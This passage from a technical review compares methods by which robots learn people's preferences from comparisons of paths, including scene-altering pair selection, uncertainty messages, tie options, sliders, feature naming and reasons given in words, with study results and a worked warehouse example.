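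People answered faster as the session went on. Lyu and colleagues take this as a sign of growing familiarity, but tired people may also speed up because they pay less attention. Comparing the early repeats with the late ones could help distinguish these explanations. Even with FARPLS, many participants felt overwhelmed by the number of pairs and wanted fewer.

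## Keeping two paths but making the question easier or the answer richer

A robot can get more from a pair without adding a third path. Take the earlier example of the rejected shortcut, which saves 20 seconds but breaks a minor rule worth 5 seconds to the person and a major one worth 40. Suppose the minor rule makes a lane one-way, the major rule closes a storage area, and the current path obeys both and takes 100 seconds. The shortcut then has a cost of 125. If $m$ is the weight of the minor rule and $M$ the weight of the major one, the refusal tells the robot only that

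$$m + M \ge 20$$

If every shortcut through the storage area also goes the wrong way down the lane, more questions like this can narrow down the total but can't show how much of it comes from each. To learn that, the robot needs either a better pair of paths or an answer that includes more than which path the person chose.

### Changing the scene to get a better pair

CRED, which Tung and colleagues tested on delivery robots and robot arms, looks for better pairs of paths by considering different hypothetical surroundings. It picks a few varied sets of weights that are plausible given the person's answers so far, and plans the best path for each set. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of these paths and keeps the pair with the highest.

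An outer search repeats this process in altered scenes. For the delivery robot, the software changes the road surfaces, for example from grass to gravel. For the arm, it moves the objects on the table. The person sees the most informative pair of paths found in any of the scenes tried.

The same idea could separate the two rules on the warehouse map. In an imagined layout with the storage area moved away from the lane, the robot could offer a shortcut that breaks only the lane rule and saves 12 seconds. The person would accept it, so $m$ is at most 12. Combined with the first answer, this means $M$ is at least 8. The inference holds only if the person would weigh the rules the same way in the real building.

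In the study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods, CRED and two alternatives. One alternative showed random paths in randomly altered scenes. The other planned paths from the robot's current average estimate, with some random variation. The table gives medians. A correlation of 1 means the learned weights scored paths just as the instructed preference did.

| How the robot made its pairs | Correlation, arm | Correlation, delivery | Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
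|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random paths and scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Current estimate | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its advantage over random paths and scenes in the accuracy of the arm's weights. All three methods showed people two paths at a time, so the differences in how easy the questions were came entirely from which paths they showed.

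The random method did at least as well as CRED on the delivery task in simulation, but it did worse with people. Its paths didn't have to reach the goal, which gave the software a wider range of features to compare but made the paths harder for people to interpret. Simulated users can't get confused, so testing only in simulation can overrate questions that people find hard to answer.

CRED's main drawback is the computing needed to search through scenes and plan several paths in each. Six questions were also few for the delivery task, since accuracy with simulated users levelled off only after about 16.

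Nadagouda and colleagues also construct pairs instead of choosing them from a list. Their method places the two options on opposite sides of its current estimate of what the person likes, in the direction where that estimate is least certain. They prefer this to also asking people for corrections or grades, which they say increases cognitive load.

### Telling people what the robot is unsure about

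A person comparing two paths usually doesn't know why the robot is asking. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues had the robot name the feature it was unsure about. The method assumes that someone has already demonstrated the task but attended to some parts more than others, for instance by keeping a coffee cup away from a laptop but not from a person sitting nearby.

Software first sorts the features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those that are still unclear and those that don't matter. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-learned features, discards its estimates for the unclear ones and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is then about the unclear features, so choosing pairs by information gain automatically produces paths that differ in them. The person then gets a message with the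 name of the unclear feature and a request to focus on it.

Twelve people tried the method with and without the adjusted starting estimate, and with and without the message. They answered 10 questions for each of two tasks in which a simulated arm carried coffee. After those questions, the adjusted estimate and the message had each improved the learned behaviour by about the same amount, and using both worked best. The researchers told participants what the robot should do, and a simulated demonstrator supplied the flawed demonstrations. The researchers also gave the robot the correct list of unclear features, so the study doesn't show how well the method works when that list is wrong.

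The message also made the questions easier. Average workload was about 17 out of 100 with the message and 25 without it, while the adjusted estimate made no difference. At least in this small study, a sentence of explanation helped people more than a better choice of pairs did.

The earlier comparison with physical demonstrations used only pairs shown with the message, so these figures change how to interpret it. Pairs without the message had an overall workload of 24.7 and 25.1, about the same as the 24.2 for demonstrations, so only the physical effort was clearly lower. The demonstration data also came from an earlier study with different participants, so differences between the studies may explain some of the gap.

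Asking people to focus on one feature can hide how they would trade it off against others. If the warehouse robot says it is unsure about the lane rule and the person considers only that rule, they will always pick the path that obeys it. The robot will learn that breaking the rule is bad, but not that it is only as bad as a 5-second delay. In Merker's simulations with one unclear feature, learning with the message improved at first and then got worse, because the answers didn't show this trade-off. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. Participants showed no significant overall preference for having the message. The researchers suggest widening the person's focus as the robot becomes surer, but haven't tested this with people.

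### Saying how much better one path is

The simplest way to enrich the answer is to add a third button, "About Equal". Bıyık and colleagues model it with a minimum perceivable difference, $t$. If a person picks between paths A and B, the probability of choosing A outright is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta (t + C_A - C_B)}}$$

and the probability of choosing B has the same form with the costs swapped. Whatever remains is the probability of "About Equal".

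Suppose $t$ is 10 seconds and $\beta$ is 0.1. The person with the 25-second preference for the current path will choose it 82% of the time, say "About Equal" 15% of the time and wrongly accept the shortcut 3% of the time. With only two buttons, they would wrongly accept it 8% of the time. The robot also learns slightly more from an outright refusal than it would with two buttons. Ignoring mistakes, a refusal means the shortcut is worse by at least 10 seconds, so $m + M$ is at least 30. An answer of "About Equal" would mean the total is between 10 and 30.

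Letting people say that two paths are about equal adds little work, and it probably makes near-ties easier because people don't have to invent a preference. But it doesn't help people who have to choose the less bad of two paths, because two equally bad paths get the same answer as two equally good ones.

The measured benefit of allowing ties is modest. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and two colleagues, 2021), simulated robots learned slightly worse without the option. Later researchers have focused on how software should use the ties. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) points out that the standard choice model doesn't allow for them. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses a model that does, and assumes that people who are forced to choose in a tie answer at random. That assumption may fail when a robot shows the preferred path again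 in the next comparison, since people might settle ties by choosing the path they know. In *RENEW* (2026), a simulated judge compared predictions in three test environments, and it made little consistent difference whether the software discarded ties or counted them as half a vote for each side.

The 2021 paper by Wilde and Bıyık replaced the buttons with a slider. The middle means no preference, and either end means a strong one. In between, the model assumes that the slider's position is proportional to the difference in cost. Suppose the person moves it all the way only when one path is at least 50 seconds better. The current path is 25 seconds better than the shortcut, so they move it halfway, and the robot learns that

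$$m + M = 45$$

This is much more precise than "at least 20", but the robot still can't tell which rule mattered. To find out, it would need a second slider answer, about a path that breaks only one of the rules. It also has to work out what moving the slider all the way means for each person, because some people do this more readily than others.

In simulated driving with 10 features, the match between the learned and true weights after 20 questions chosen by information gain was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with three buttons, including "About Equal", where 1 is a perfect match. Two studies with 18 and 14 people then used videos of a robot serving a drink. After 10 questions, the slider weights predicted people's answers to new questions significantly better, but people also gave those answers with a slider, which may have favoured it.

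However, people didn't rate the final path significantly higher. They also found the slider slightly but consistently harder to use than the buttons, and no more expressive. A robot may learn the weights more precisely without finding a better path, as the earlier comparison of information gain and maximum regret showed.

Real slider answers were also much less exact than the simulated ones. The researchers set the typical error at 0.1 in the simulations but 0.35 in the studies, on a slider that runs from −1 to 1. A full move is worth 50 seconds, so an error of 0.35 is 17.5 seconds, and the total weight of the two rules could easily be anywhere from about 28 to 63.

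Response times might show how strong a preference is without extra work for the person. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. If the person rejects the shortcut at once, the robot could infer that they consider it much worse. Response times would be harder to interpret with robot videos, because people also take longer when they replay a clip, get tired or look away.

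### Naming the feature that decided the choice

When someone rejects a shortcut that breaks two rules, neither a slider answer nor their response time can show which rule led them to reject it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people after each choice which feature was most responsible for it. Wilde and colleagues suggested using this question to resolve the ambiguity of a rejected shortcut, but warned that it would complicate the interaction.

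Basu and colleagues assume that people tend to name the feature that contributes most to the difference in cost. For the shortcut, the time saved contributes 20 seconds, the lane rule 5 and the storage rule 40. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the usual exponential formula, the person names the storage rule about 86% of the time. If the robot treats that answer as certain, it concludes that the storage rule outweighs both the lane rule and the time saved, so $M$ is at least 20. The lane rule could still be worth almost nothing, so the robot could sensibly offer a shortcut that breaks only that rule next.

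This conclusion may be too strong. Time counted in the shortcut's favour, so nobody would give it as a reason for refusing. If the person was only choosing between the two rules, the answer means $M$ is at least as large as $m$, and therefore at least 10. Basu and colleagues mention a model that accounts for direction, but they used the simpler one.

Ten students with driving experience tested the method on a simulated car with seven features. Choosing between two paths gives one bit of information, and naming one of the seven features can add up to 2.8 more. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked them to name a feature, then compared the resulting driving in 10 new situations. They preferred the car trained with the extra question 74% of the time, and rated the question's usefulness at 5.8 out of 7.

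The test gave both methods the same number of pairs, but the method with feature questions asked up to twice as many questions. Without response times, we can't tell which method teaches the robot more per minute. The feature method also used simpler pairs. To make the feature question useful, the software chose paths that differed in only a few features, and in a pilot study people's choices between such paths were much more reliable ($\beta$ was 5.65, compared with 1.6 for plain comparisons). Some of the improvement may therefore come from the simpler pairs.

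People also need an answer they can give when no single feature stands out. Letting simulated users answer "I don't know" improved the robot's learning, but the robot learned much worse when it predicted those answers while choosing questions.

The method only works if people can understand the features. Understanding them is easy in the warehouse, where people drew the rules themselves and the screen already lists the rules each path breaks, so naming one might take one extra click. It is much harder when software has learned its own features from camera images.

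### Giving reasons and corrections in words

More recent systems accept ordinary language instead of a choice from a fixed list. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), people compare two paths and give a short reason in their own words, such as "because it avoids collisions". An earlier method by Peng and colleagues (2024) asks people which features matter and has them compare the options on each one, but it needs a hand-designed list of features.

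Their example is a robot learning to pick up a box big enough for toys. If every question shows a large red box and a small blue one, the robot can't tell whether the person cares about size or colour, and may later choose a small red box over a large blue one. Similarly, if every shortcut breaks both warehouse rules, the robot can't tell which rule the person cares about.

The software turns the reason into a direction in the space it uses to represent paths. It then splits each path's score into a part that lies along that direction and a part that doesn't, and trains the first part to explain the choice. One version requires the rest of the score to be equal for both paths. That requirement would be wrong for the shortcut, which also saves time the person values. A looser version only requires the stated reason to count for more than everything else.

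In simulated tasks, reasons improved the accuracy of the learned scores by up to 1.5 times when a misleading pattern, such as colour, changed. In the best case, they also doubled performance on new tasks. Simulations can't measure how much effort people need to give reasons.

Hirota and colleagues go further and drop the second path. The person watches one path and says how to improve it, for example "move farther from the stove". Pairs are used only beforehand, to train the software on descriptions of how two paths differ. The robot treats each remark as a preference for an imagined, improved path over the one it showed, and assumes that the person mentioned what mattered most. If someone watching the shortcut says "stay out of the storage area", the robot infers that avoiding that area matters more than the lane. But it can't tell from the remark how long a detour the person would accept.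 A comparison with the 100-second path would help establish that.

Ten people used both methods to teach a real robot arm to fetch a spoon without hitting a pan, with 20 questions each. They scored the language method 23.9% higher on average in a survey, and their ratings of the learned motion improved faster with it. They also spent 11.3% less time on each language question, even though they had to type, because they watched one motion instead of two. Nine found the language method time-efficient, while one said the same of comparisons.

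Yet eight people found comparisons convenient, while only six found language convenient. A method that saves time may not save effort, and a person may prefer clicking a button to finding the right words. The comparisons also used randomly chosen motions, so well-chosen pairs might have done better.

The language system handles only one feature per remark and only objects it has seen in training. It would also struggle with a vague warning such as "be careful around that stove", which doesn't specify whether the robot should slow down or keep its distance.
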